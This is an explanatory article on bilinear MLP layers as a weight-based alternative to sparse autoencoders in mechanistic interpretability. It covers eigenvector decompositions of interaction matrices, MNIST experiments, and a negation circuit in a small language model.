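# Bilinear MLPs as an alternative to interpreting activations with sparse dictionaries

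## Why look for an alternative to sparse dictionaries

A bilinear MLP is a neural-network layer whose only nonlinear step is multiplying two linear projections of its input, so anyone who has its weights can write down exactly what it computes. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) proposed building networks from such layers so that researchers could learn how a model works by studying its weights. The dominant method at the time was to record a model's internal activity on a large dataset and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to sort that activity into recognisable pieces. Both approaches belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow.

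### Features, superposition and dictionaries

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform each position's vector separately, using weight matrices and a nonlinearity. MLP layers contain about two thirds of the parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023), the paper that led to the bilinear proposal.

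A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that appears to stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a negative mood. A neuron is a single number in the middle of an MLP layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, rather than each representing one feature as researchers first hoped. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, but the interference stays small if only a few features are active at a time, and the nonlinearity can remove some of it.

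A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those overlapping directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of non-negative numbers, f(x) = σ(Ex + b), usually much longer than x, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list, x̂ = Df(x) + c. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂, plus a penalty that grows as more entries of f(x) become active. The columns of D form the sparse dictionary. Each column is a direction, and the matching entry of f(x) gives its strength on the current input. To find out what a direction stands for, people read the passages on which it is active, or have a language model read them.

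Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a sparse hidden layer, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can then study the transcoder instead of the original layer.

### The original complaints

Pearce and colleagues object that a dictionary shows which features are present but not how the model formed them or what they do next. Suppose one SAE finds a feature for negation at the input of an MLP layer, and another finds a feature for "not good" at its output. The researcher can now list the features on each side of the layer, but still doesn't know how the weights turn one set into the other.

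One way to estimate the missing links is to use gradients, which measure how much the output feature would change if the input feature grew by a tiny amount. This is a linear approximation around one input, and it can fail when features interact. For example, suppose an output feature is the product of two input features, so it appears only when both are present. On an input that contains neither, both gradients are zero and the estimate shows no link. A transcoder avoids this problem, but it is a substitute for the layer, and its accuracy depends on how well it was trained.

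Both methods also need a dataset, and Pearce and colleagues warned that the methods could do badly on inputs unlike those in it. This matters for safety because the dataset may not include the most worrying situations. However, their experiments did not test a transcoder on such inputs. They hoped that circuits read from the weights would be more robust, and that researchers could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's output by measuring how much of the weights a circuit leaves out.

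These complaints are about the computation that connects features, so they could hold even if dictionaries found the right features. The paper's own language-model experiments use SAE features. Most of the evidence against the features themselves came out later, some of it from the same researchers.

### What later evidence did to dictionaries

Leask and colleagues, including Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey, asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken down further. They first added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. They counted a feature as new if adding it helped the smaller dictionary reconstruct activations better, which showed that it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and classed 657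 features of the larger one as new, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Small dictionaries miss features, and the sparsity penalty can push large ones to combine features that the network represents separately. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give every combination its own feature and describe the same square with one. The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, though it contains no new information. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It split an "Einstein" feature into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

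The features an SAE learns depend even on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Many of the unshared features had good interpretations, which suggests that any single run misses real structure. SAEs with an older type of sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

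*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends dictionaries against some of these criticisms. It assumes that a model's representations are sparse sums of basic features, and proves that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all of these features will still recover the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries recover more. Different dictionaries would then disagree mainly about the rarer features. The paper tests this on two large embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector) with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger size. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of data shared 26–59% of their features, while a standard non-sparse method shared at most 15% and mostly none. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew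 and came back when it grew further, which the paper's theory predicts but the usual account, in which features split endlessly, does not.

This is a serious reply to the claim that dictionary features are arbitrary. It is a weaker reply to the concern about random seeds, because agreement across sizes is not the same as agreement across seeds, and embedding models may not behave like the MLP layers that Paulo and Belrose studied. It also doesn't answer the complaint of Pearce and colleagues, since a complete and stable list of features would still not show how the weights turn one feature into another.

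Sparse dictionaries also did worse than a simpler method in a practical test. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. Their test included kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the detectors had not seen. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the raw activations, was nearly perfect even on these. A detector using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar new examples, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information.

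Of the later results, this one is the most relevant to the worry about unfamiliar inputs, although it tests detectors rather than explanations of a layer. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards. They did not call SAEs useless, and the features had helped them spot accidental formatting differences in their own data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on that kind of data cleaning with simpler methods, but allowed that SAEs might be useful for other tasks. Poor labelling may account for some of the criticism of SAEs. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga discusses a 2025 finding that SAEs with automatic labels seemed to work as well on randomly initialised networks as on trained ones, and takes it mostly as a sign that automatic labelling is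 still poor.

By the end of 2026 dictionaries were still in use, but researchers had less ambitious goals for them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with measurable results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models into interpretable components towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant.

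A more radical challenge is to superposition itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for it and that researchers can study neurons directly. The main example is InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in the MLP layers of language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. Cammarata calls the larger claim a working hypothesis. If it is correct, it weakens the case for dictionaries and some of the case for bilinear layers, because ordinary layers would be less opaque than proponents of both approaches believed.

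### Bilinear layers and Sharkey's argument

An ordinary MLP layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix. The classic activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many current models use a gated linear unit (GLU), which makes two projections of the input and multiplies them:

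g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

Here σ is the activation function and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. In SwiGLU, the common version, σ is a smooth function called Swish. A bilinear layer is a GLU without σ:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

In both cases an output projection P then gives the layer's output, Pg(x). (Biases, the constants that many layers add, are left out here.)

Without σ, each entry of g(x) can be multiplied out into a polynomial. For example, suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and one entry of g(x) is (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂). This equals 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂². The coefficients are computed directly from the weights and hold for every input, whether or not it resembles the training data.

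Sharkey applies the same algebra to features. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and each a is its strength. A ReLU layer's output is then m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is a list of ones and zeros marking which units are on. Explaining m(x) in terms of the input features would explain why the layer produces the output it does. But the general way to get m(x) is to run the input through the layer and see which units are on, so the explanation is circular.

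Interactions between features are hard to work out because a ReLU unit switches on or off according to its total input. Suppose features A and C each add 2 to that total and feature B subtracts 3. The unit outputs 2 for A alone, 2 for C alone, and 0 for B alone. It outputs 4 for A and C together, and 0 for B with either of them. If features interacted only in pairs, these results would imply an output of 0 for all three together, but the actual output is 1. With dozens of active features, there are soon too many combinations to check.

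In a bilinear layer the place of m(x) goes to Wx, which is linear in the input. For two features the product expands to

a₁²(Wd₁ ⊙ Vd₁) + a₁a₂(Wd₁ ⊙ Vd₂ + Wd₂ ⊙ Vd₁) + a₂²(Wd₂ ⊙ Vd₂)

When two features are active, the output is a sum of three terms, one for each feature's interaction with itself and one for their interaction with each other. A third feature would add its own terms and leave these three unchanged. The output is a sum over pairs however many features are active, so a researcher can study each pair alone and add up the results. Sharkey calls this "additively pairwise nonlinear", as opposed to the full nonlinearity of a standard MLP.

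One difficulty with this argument is the number of feature pairs, which is about 50 million per output for ten thousand input features. Sharkey assumes that people can understand large linear objects, if necessary by starting with the largest coefficients, and remarks that without this assumption even a large linear regression would be uninterpretable. He also suggests using standard tensor decompositions to find the most important structure. Another difficulty is that the sum over features requires already knowing the features, which in practice may still mean training a dictionary.

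Sharkey hoped researchers could understand a network without listing all its features. A network might represent a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, which would be too many to list. A programmer can understand a program without going through every input it might receive, because the code is much shorter than the list of inputs. Similarly, researchers might learn how a layer builds features from a smaller set of primitive ones, and so understand features they had never listed. Sharkey called this part speculative and left it for later experiments to test. The note contains no experiments, only algebra and earlier evidence that bilinear layers perform competitively.

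Sharkey, one of the researchers looking for an alternative, had also co-written one of the 2023 papers that introduced SAEs for language models. The experimental work began at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, and led to a workshop paper in June 2024. That paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), used eigenvectors to take apart bilinear layers in small image classifiers and, more tentatively, in small language models. Jose Oramas and Sharkey joined the three researchers for a fuller paper in October 2024, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

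## How a bilinear layer is decomposed, and what this showed in image classifiers

Sharkey's algebra turns a bilinear layer's output into a sum over pairs of inputs, which is exact but far too long to read. Pearce and colleagues shorten it by collecting the coefficients for one output in a matrix and finding the matrix's eigenvectors. These are input directions that contribute to the output independently of each other. They tested the method mainly on image classifiers, where each input direction is a picture people can look at.

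### From weights to an interaction matrix

Write wₐ and vₐ for row a of the weight matrices W and V. Hidden unit a then computes

g(x)ₐ = (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢvₐⱼ xᵢxⱼ

The number bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ is the coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ in unit a. Together, these numbers form the bilinear tensor, a three-way array with one axis for outputs and two for inputs. Multiplying the array by the output matrix P replaces the hidden units with the layer's outputs.

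Researchers usually want to explain a direction in the output, such as the one that raises a classifier's score for the digit 3. For an output direction u, they add up the slices of the tensor, weighting each slice by the matching entry of u. The result is the interaction matrix Q, and the output along u is

xᵀQx = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

The same step works for comparisons. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition* that subtracting one output's matrix from another's gives the matrix for the difference between the two outputs.

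Only the sum of Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ affects the output, because xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, so replacing both entries with their average doesn't change the output. This replacement keeps the symmetric part of Q, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and drops the antisymmetric part, ½(Q − Qᵀ), which contributes zero for every input. It is useful because a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other.

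Tensors can also describe ordinary transformers. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) covers TensorLens, which writes a whole transformer as one tensor. But that tensor depends on the input, so researchers can't get it from the weights alone.

### Eigenvectors, and what truncation loses

An eigenvector of Q is a direction e that Q only stretches, so that Qe = λe, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If e₁, e₂, … are the eigenvectors, each of length one, the output along u becomes

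λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term is the square of the input's component along one eigenvector, multiplied by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and there are no cross terms. With 512 inputs, the original polynomial has 131,328 separate coefficients, while the new sum has at most 512 terms.

The new sum has no reconstruction error because it is the same polynomial in rotated coordinates. Computing it requires no data or random seed. For a given layer and output direction, the eigenvectors are fixed apart from their signs, unless two eigenvalues are equal. The decomposition therefore cannot produce the disagreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found in sparse autoencoders, although two separately trained models can still differ.

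Researchers can approximate Q by keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign. This gives the closest approximation to Q for any given number of eigenvectors. The error on an input is the sum of the dropped terms, and it can't exceed the largest dropped eigenvalue, ignoring sign, times the squared length of the input. This is a simple case of the provable bounds Pearce and colleagues hoped for. But the closest approximation to Q need not be the best one for the inputs a model actually receives, since these might lie mostly along directions with small eigenvalues.

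A layer with two inputs and the output x₁x₂ is small enough to work through by hand. One hidden unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes it. Its interaction matrix has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, so the symmetric version has 0.5 in both off-diagonal places. The eigenvalues are +0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2:

x₁x₂ = 0.5 · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5 · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

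The input (3, 2) gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, and (3, 0) gives 2.25 − 2.25 = 0. For inputs that are zero or positive, the pair of eigenvectors acts like an AND gate, because the output is positive only when both inputs are positive.

Keeping only the positive eigenvector changes these outputs to 6.25 and 2.25. The first is close, but the second should be zero, so the result is no longer an AND gate. Someone who looked only at that eigenvector would conclude that either input alone is enough. The eigenvectors also represent the sum and difference of the two inputs, whereas a person would more naturally name the inputs themselves.

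### Extensions of the method

When there is no obvious output direction to start from, Pearce and colleagues use a higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD). They flatten the tensor's two input axes into one, which gives a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs. A standard SVD of that matrix produces a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, which they can split into eigenvectors as before. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. The next direction depended on which way the top stroke ran. They found these results no easier to interpret than those from analyzing each digit separately, but expect the method to be more useful, and to need more computation, for models with many outputs.

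Biases need only a small change. With biases b and c, the layer expands to

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = (Wx ⊙ Vx) + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + (b ⊙ c)

The output of a bilinear layer with biases has an interaction part, a linear part and a constant. Appending a 1 to the input and the biases to the weight matrices lets all three be written as products of pairs of inputs, so the same decomposition applies. A layer without biases has only the interaction part, so it gives the same output for x and −x. Pearce and colleagues say this caused no trouble in realistic tasks, and most of their models have no biases.

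The method also works for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) derives a version in which each eigenvector is a small filter, called an "eigenfilter".

### Digits and clothes

The main image experiments used MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Pearce and colleagues trained a model with a linear embedding from 784 pixels to 512 numbers, one bilinear layer with 512 hidden units, and a linear head that produces ten class scores, so each score is exactly a quadratic function of the pixels. They took the head's direction for each class as u, found the eigenvectors, and mapped them back through the embedding to get pictures.

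For digits, the top positive eigenvector usually emphasised a characteristic stroke or resembled a typical example of the digit. For clothing, the top eigenvectors responded to edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors matched its horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit.

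Negative eigenvectors lower a score, and they are just as important as positive ones. For the digit 4, the largest positive eigenvalue was 0.15 and the most negative was −0.22. The strongest negative eigenvector matched a pattern that would turn a 4 into a 9. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors contributed about equally to the scores for 5, 6 and 8. The model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors reduced the score for 5 much less than the other two.

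One eigenvector alone can be misleading. In the June 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. They say the strongest negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, probably cancels out this activation. A person therefore still has to work out how the terms combine, even though the decomposition is complete.

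The top eigenvectors were fairly stable across training runs. Pearce and colleagues trained five models at each of several sizes, and the top eigenvectors of models of the same size had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, generally higher for larger models. Similarity was lower between models of different sizes. In the workshop paper, when the top eigenvectors of a model with 300 dimensions were matched to their closest counterparts in a model with 30, the similarities were only 0.5 to 0.6, though the matched eigenvectors could still look alike. The stability is encouraging compared with the low agreement between sparse autoencoders, but the comparison is loose because a one-layer digit classifier has far less to learn than a language model.

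A few eigenvectors were also enough to classify digits well. In the workshop paper, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit, counting both positive and negative ones, reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The ICLR paper reports a much smaller drop, 0.01%, for "only a handful of eigenvectors", but this is hard to check because its plot of the accuracy drop has no label below 0.1%. The workshop paper's figure is safer to rely on, and it is good evidence that the model's computation is low-rank.

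### A test with a known answer

Pictures that look meaningful can mislead, so Pearce and colleagues also tried a task where the right explanation was known. In 2023, Stephen Casper had trained a small convolutional network to sort MNIST images into two groups by a secret rule, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered it in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII* (2023). Under the rule, an image belonged to one group if it was very similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to the inverse of that picture, and to the other group if it was not.

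Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found this by plotting the activations of a layer of 200 neurons, generating images that strongly activated each neuron, and using a clue image that Casper had supplied. Their reconstructed rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. They then replaced neurons' activations with ones from other images that their explanation treated as equivalent, which left about 93–94% of the network's labels unchanged.

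The eigenvector method can't analyse Casper's convolutional network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task. They decomposed the difference between its two output scores and found one large eigenvalue of about 0.19, with the next largest about 0.04 in magnitude. The main eigenvector looked like the target picture. Its positive regions matched the target and its negative regions matched the inverse, and squaring gives a high value in either case. They didn't need the dataset or the clue for this analysis.

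The result is a success for reading an algorithm from weights, but the task suited the method unusually well. One squared dot product computes almost exactly the rule the task required, which accepts both a picture and its inverse. The researchers also knew the answer in advance and used their own model. The model needed biases to learn a threshold for similarity. Without them, it relied on other quadratic patterns in the data, which generalised poorly.

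### Adversarial masks from the weights

If the eigenvectors drive the classifier's predictions, we should be able to use them to cause errors. Pearce and colleagues built adversarial masks, fixed patterns that make a model misclassify the images they are added to. They computed the masks from the weights without running the model.

Adding an eigenvector for 3 directly might also raise the scores for other digits, because eigenvectors for different digits can overlap, although those for the same digit are at right angles to each other. To avoid this, Pearce and colleagues applied a pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse, to a set of ten eigenvectors. The resulting mask for 3 doesn't look like a 3, but it has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine.

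Masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3 reduced accuracy significantly more than copies with their pixels randomly shuffled, and the model misclassified more images as 3s. This happened even though the model had been trained on noisy images, which should make it more robust. Another mask used only pixels near the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of samples. It worked on a model trained without noise, whose eigenvectors had large values at those pixels. Shuffling keeps a mask's overall strength but removes its pattern, so the comparison is good evidence that the pattern matters. The paper does not compare the masks with standard attacks, so it doesn't show that this attack is a strong one.

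### Clean eigenvectors depend on training

The image-classifier results depended on adding random noise to the training images, which made the eigenvectors cleaner and more digit-like. Without noise, the eigenvectors were much messier and put large weights on stray pixels, a sign that the models had overfitted to unusual images. Pearce and colleagues tried other common techniques, but none worked as well. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had little effect, and shifting, rotating or blurring the images did not stop the overfitting.

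On MNIST, the noise had little effect on test accuracy. As its strength rose from zero to well above that of an average digit, accuracy went from 97.6% to 98.1%, stayed there, and then fell to 97.8% and 97.2%. An exact decomposition of a model that uses stray pixels should contain stray pixels, so the messy eigenvectors aren't a failure of the method, and Pearce and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to find overfitting. But it means a bilinear architecture doesn't guarantee readable weights. Many different sets of weights perform about equally well, so training has to favour the readable ones.

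The paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. In the main text, Pearce and colleagues write that more noise gives a lower-rank set of eigenvalues, and refer to an appendix. The appendix measures the effective number of eigenvalues as (Σ|λ|)²/Σλ², which equals 10 for ten eigenvalues of equal size and 1 if only one is nonzero. By this measure, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced it. The appendix should take priority because it contains the measurements. Noise makes the picture of each eigenvector cleaner, but researchers who want only a few to inspect also need weight decay. In the workshop paper, models trained with both performed as well as models trained with neither.

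### Right angles and mixed meanings

A harder problem is that the eigenvectors of one matrix must be at right angles to each other, even if the network's features are not. Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are two meaningful directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The eigenvectors are then proportional to a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, and neither is a feature the network uses. Keeping only the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue would merge the two features and discard the information needed to distinguish them.

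Pearce and colleagues expect this to matter most when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest applying sparse dictionary methods to the bilinear tensor itself, which would allow features that are not at right angles. The dictionary would then come from weights instead of activations.

An eigenvector can also mix several meanings. Because each term is squared, an input can activate an eigenvector by matching either its positive or its negative regions. In the workshop paper, one eigenvector for the digit 1 had 1s with one slant in its positive regions and 1s with another slant in its negative regions. Pearce and colleagues describe a hypothetical version of MNIST in which each digit fills only one quarter of the image. Its eigenvectors would probably combine unrelated patterns from all four quarters, since they would never appear together and so would not interfere.

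The same reasoning led researchers to superposition, and it applies more strongly to language, where any one text contains only a tiny share of the possible words and topics. The workshop paper concluded that eigenvectors alone would not give features with single meanings, and that researchers would probably need to add something like dictionary learning. MNIST may have been a favourable case because it has few classes and its images are all centred and broadly alike.

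### Do bilinear layers keep computations apart?

Mixed eigenvectors would matter less if bilinear networks tended to store separate computations separately. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this on small synthetic tasks in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. In one task, the input had three parts, and the target was the sum of two interactions, one between parts one and two and the other between parts two and three. They tried to delete the first interaction by removing hidden units. In the bilinear model, they could remove nearly all of it while keeping over 90% of the second. In a ReLU model, both interactions declined together.

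They also trained models to add one on a cycle of 400 numbers and applied the learned step repeatedly. The bilinear model stayed accurate for about 80 steps, while models with ReLU and similar activations failed within ten. SwiGLU and the closely related GeGLU did almost as well as the bilinear model, so the advantage seems to come from multiplying two projections, not from removing the activation function. Current language models already use this multiplication.

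The comparison was also uneven. In several tasks, including the cycle, the bilinear model received the two inputs on separate branches, so its design already specified what to multiply. The other models received the inputs joined together. In the cycle task, the second input only identified the function, and there was only one, so the bilinear model was in effect a linear map from each number's embedding to the scores. The three-part task is better evidence because both branches received the whole input, but there the bilinear model was compared only with ReLU. Nema and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a clear algebraic structure and do not expect the results to carry over automatically to perception or open-ended problems.

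## Language models, where dictionaries return, and networks of many layers

The eigenvector method requires a researcher to choose an output direction first. This is easy in a digit classifier, because each digit has its own direction. A language model also has a direction for each token it can predict, and these work well when the model has a single layer. But a layer in the middle of a deep model mostly produces vectors for later layers to use, and nobody knows in advance which directions in those vectors are meaningful. For deep models, Pearce and colleagues therefore returned to sparse autoencoders, the method they had hoped to improve on.

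### A one-layer model without a dictionary

In the June 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues studied the easy case, a one-layer transformer, which they trained on a dataset of short stories in simple English called TinyStories. Some of the model's rules were visible directly in its weights. The researchers looked for pairs of an earlier token and the current token that make the model predict a quotation mark. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon.

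The eigenvectors were harder to interpret. For the word "swim", the first results mostly reflected grammar that applies to any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to aquatic animals, and a negative one to water people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. The top positive eigenvector mixed two contexts, the phrase "love to" and putting on clothes (as in "swimsuit"). Although computing the eigenvectors took no data, the researchers had to look at the passages that activated each one most to interpret it, because a language model's eigenvectors can't be viewed as images.

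### Rewriting the tensor in SAE features

The main language experiments used a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 features on the vectors entering and leaving its MLP layers, allowing 30 features to be active at a time.

Suppose the input SAE describes a layer's input as x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where each f is a dictionary direction and each z is its strength. Let eₐ be the direction that the output SAE's encoder uses to detect output feature a. The strength of that feature is then approximately

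ReLU(Σ b̃ₐₘₙ zₘzₙ), where b̃ₐₘₙ = Σᵢⱼₖ eₐᵢ bᵢⱼₖ fₘⱼ fₙₖ

The first sum runs over all pairs of input features m and n. The coefficient b̃ₐₘₙ, computed from the weights of the layer and the two SAEs, measures how strongly the two features together drive output feature a. Each output feature has about 2.1 million such pairs. With 30 input features active, only 465 of them contribute.

This largely answers the original complaint about dictionaries. A researcher who has an input feature and an output feature can look up how the weights connect them, without gradients or a transcoder.

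Using SAEs makes the result inexact. If the input SAE misses some part of x, the formula leaves out that part's interactions with itself and with everything else. The SAEs also learn their features from a dataset, so a circuit can't include a feature they never learned. The eigenvector analysis is less affected by these problems because it uses the layer's real input and needs only the output SAE. Researchers then use the input SAE to help name the eigenvectors.

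### The negation circuit

The paper's main example involves two output features in layer 4 that are active on words such as "not" and "never". They point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. The "not-good" feature, which Pearce and colleagues presumably named after the phrase it helps to complete, makes the model more likely to continue with a positive word such as "good" or "nice". The "not-bad" feature does the same for negative words.

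The not-good feature requires both a negation and input features that would otherwise lead to a negative word. In a gloomy story, for instance, "the dog was" might lead to "sad", while "the dog was not" should lead to "happy". Sentiment features interact strongly with negation features and hardly at all with themselves, so the circuit resembles an AND gate.

The interaction matrix for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector becomes much more active and the output feature turns on.

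These two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66 when it was active, and 0.76 at large activations. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44% of the variance, so more than half remains unexplained.

Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. The interactions come directly from the weights, but the evidence that two eigenvectors capture the feature is only correlational. Pearce and colleagues had used eigenvectors to change the digit classifier's predictions, but here they did not test whether removing the two eigenvectors would stop the model from predicting "good" after "not".

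### The wider test, and how much depends on the dictionary

To find out whether other features are as simple, Pearce and colleagues measured the same kind of correlation in three models, each at about two thirds of its depth. One was the TinyStories model, and the other two had 162 million and 335 million parameters and were trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75, and those with low correlations were generally only weakly active.

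This is encouraging, since an exact description could take hundreds of eigenvectors. However, the researchers counted only inputs on which the feature was active, because noise dominates the others. The score therefore doesn't count false alarms, where the two eigenvectors predict a strong activation but the feature is off. Dropping an eigenvector from an AND gate causes this kind of error.

An appendix makes the result harder to interpret. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured how well two eigenvectors approximated the features. Deleting the layer's output makes the model perform worse. In the table, "loss recovered" is the share of that drop in performance avoided by replacing the output with the SAE's reconstruction.

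| Training time (relative) | Mean correlation | Loss recovered | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 61% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 65% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 65% | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 66% | 0.15 |

The layer was the same in all five cases, so the whole rise from 0.17 to 0.59 comes from the dictionary. Pearce and colleagues think the SAEs go through a "hidden" transition near convergence that barely shows in the usual measures. On this reading, the layer does compute low-rank features, but an SAE learns them only after long training. The distribution of scores fits this account, since features in the less-trained SAEs fell into two groups, with high and low correlations, and the low group disappeared with more training. If this is right, the correlation would also be a useful new test of a dictionary's quality.

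Long training might instead favour directions that a few eigenvectors happen to approximate well, whether or not the model uses them. The researchers found little relation between how often a feature is active and how well eigenvectors approximate it, so the cause is probably not just that training favours common features. Scores for random output directions, or for SAEs trained from other seeds, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports neither. The correlation was still rising when the longest run ended. For now, it's safest to treat these scores as describing the layer and the dictionary together.

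The choice of dictionary could also affect individual circuits. A second dictionary might describe the negation circuit with different features, since these SAEs are of the TopK type. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, TopK SAEs trained from different seeds had fewer features in common than SAEs of an older type.

Pearce and colleagues also don't directly compare their circuits with those from SAEs and gradients, or from transcoders. They argue that a similar circuit would be harder to find in a conventional MLP, which is plausible but untested. Conventional MLPs may be easier to trace than they assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled a model's subject-verb agreement with a circuit of about 100 ordinary MLP neurons.

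### From one layer to many

Each of these circuits lies within a single layer. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues also tried to follow a computation through several layers by repeating the decomposition. They used each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it, found that direction's eigenvectors, and continued down to the input.

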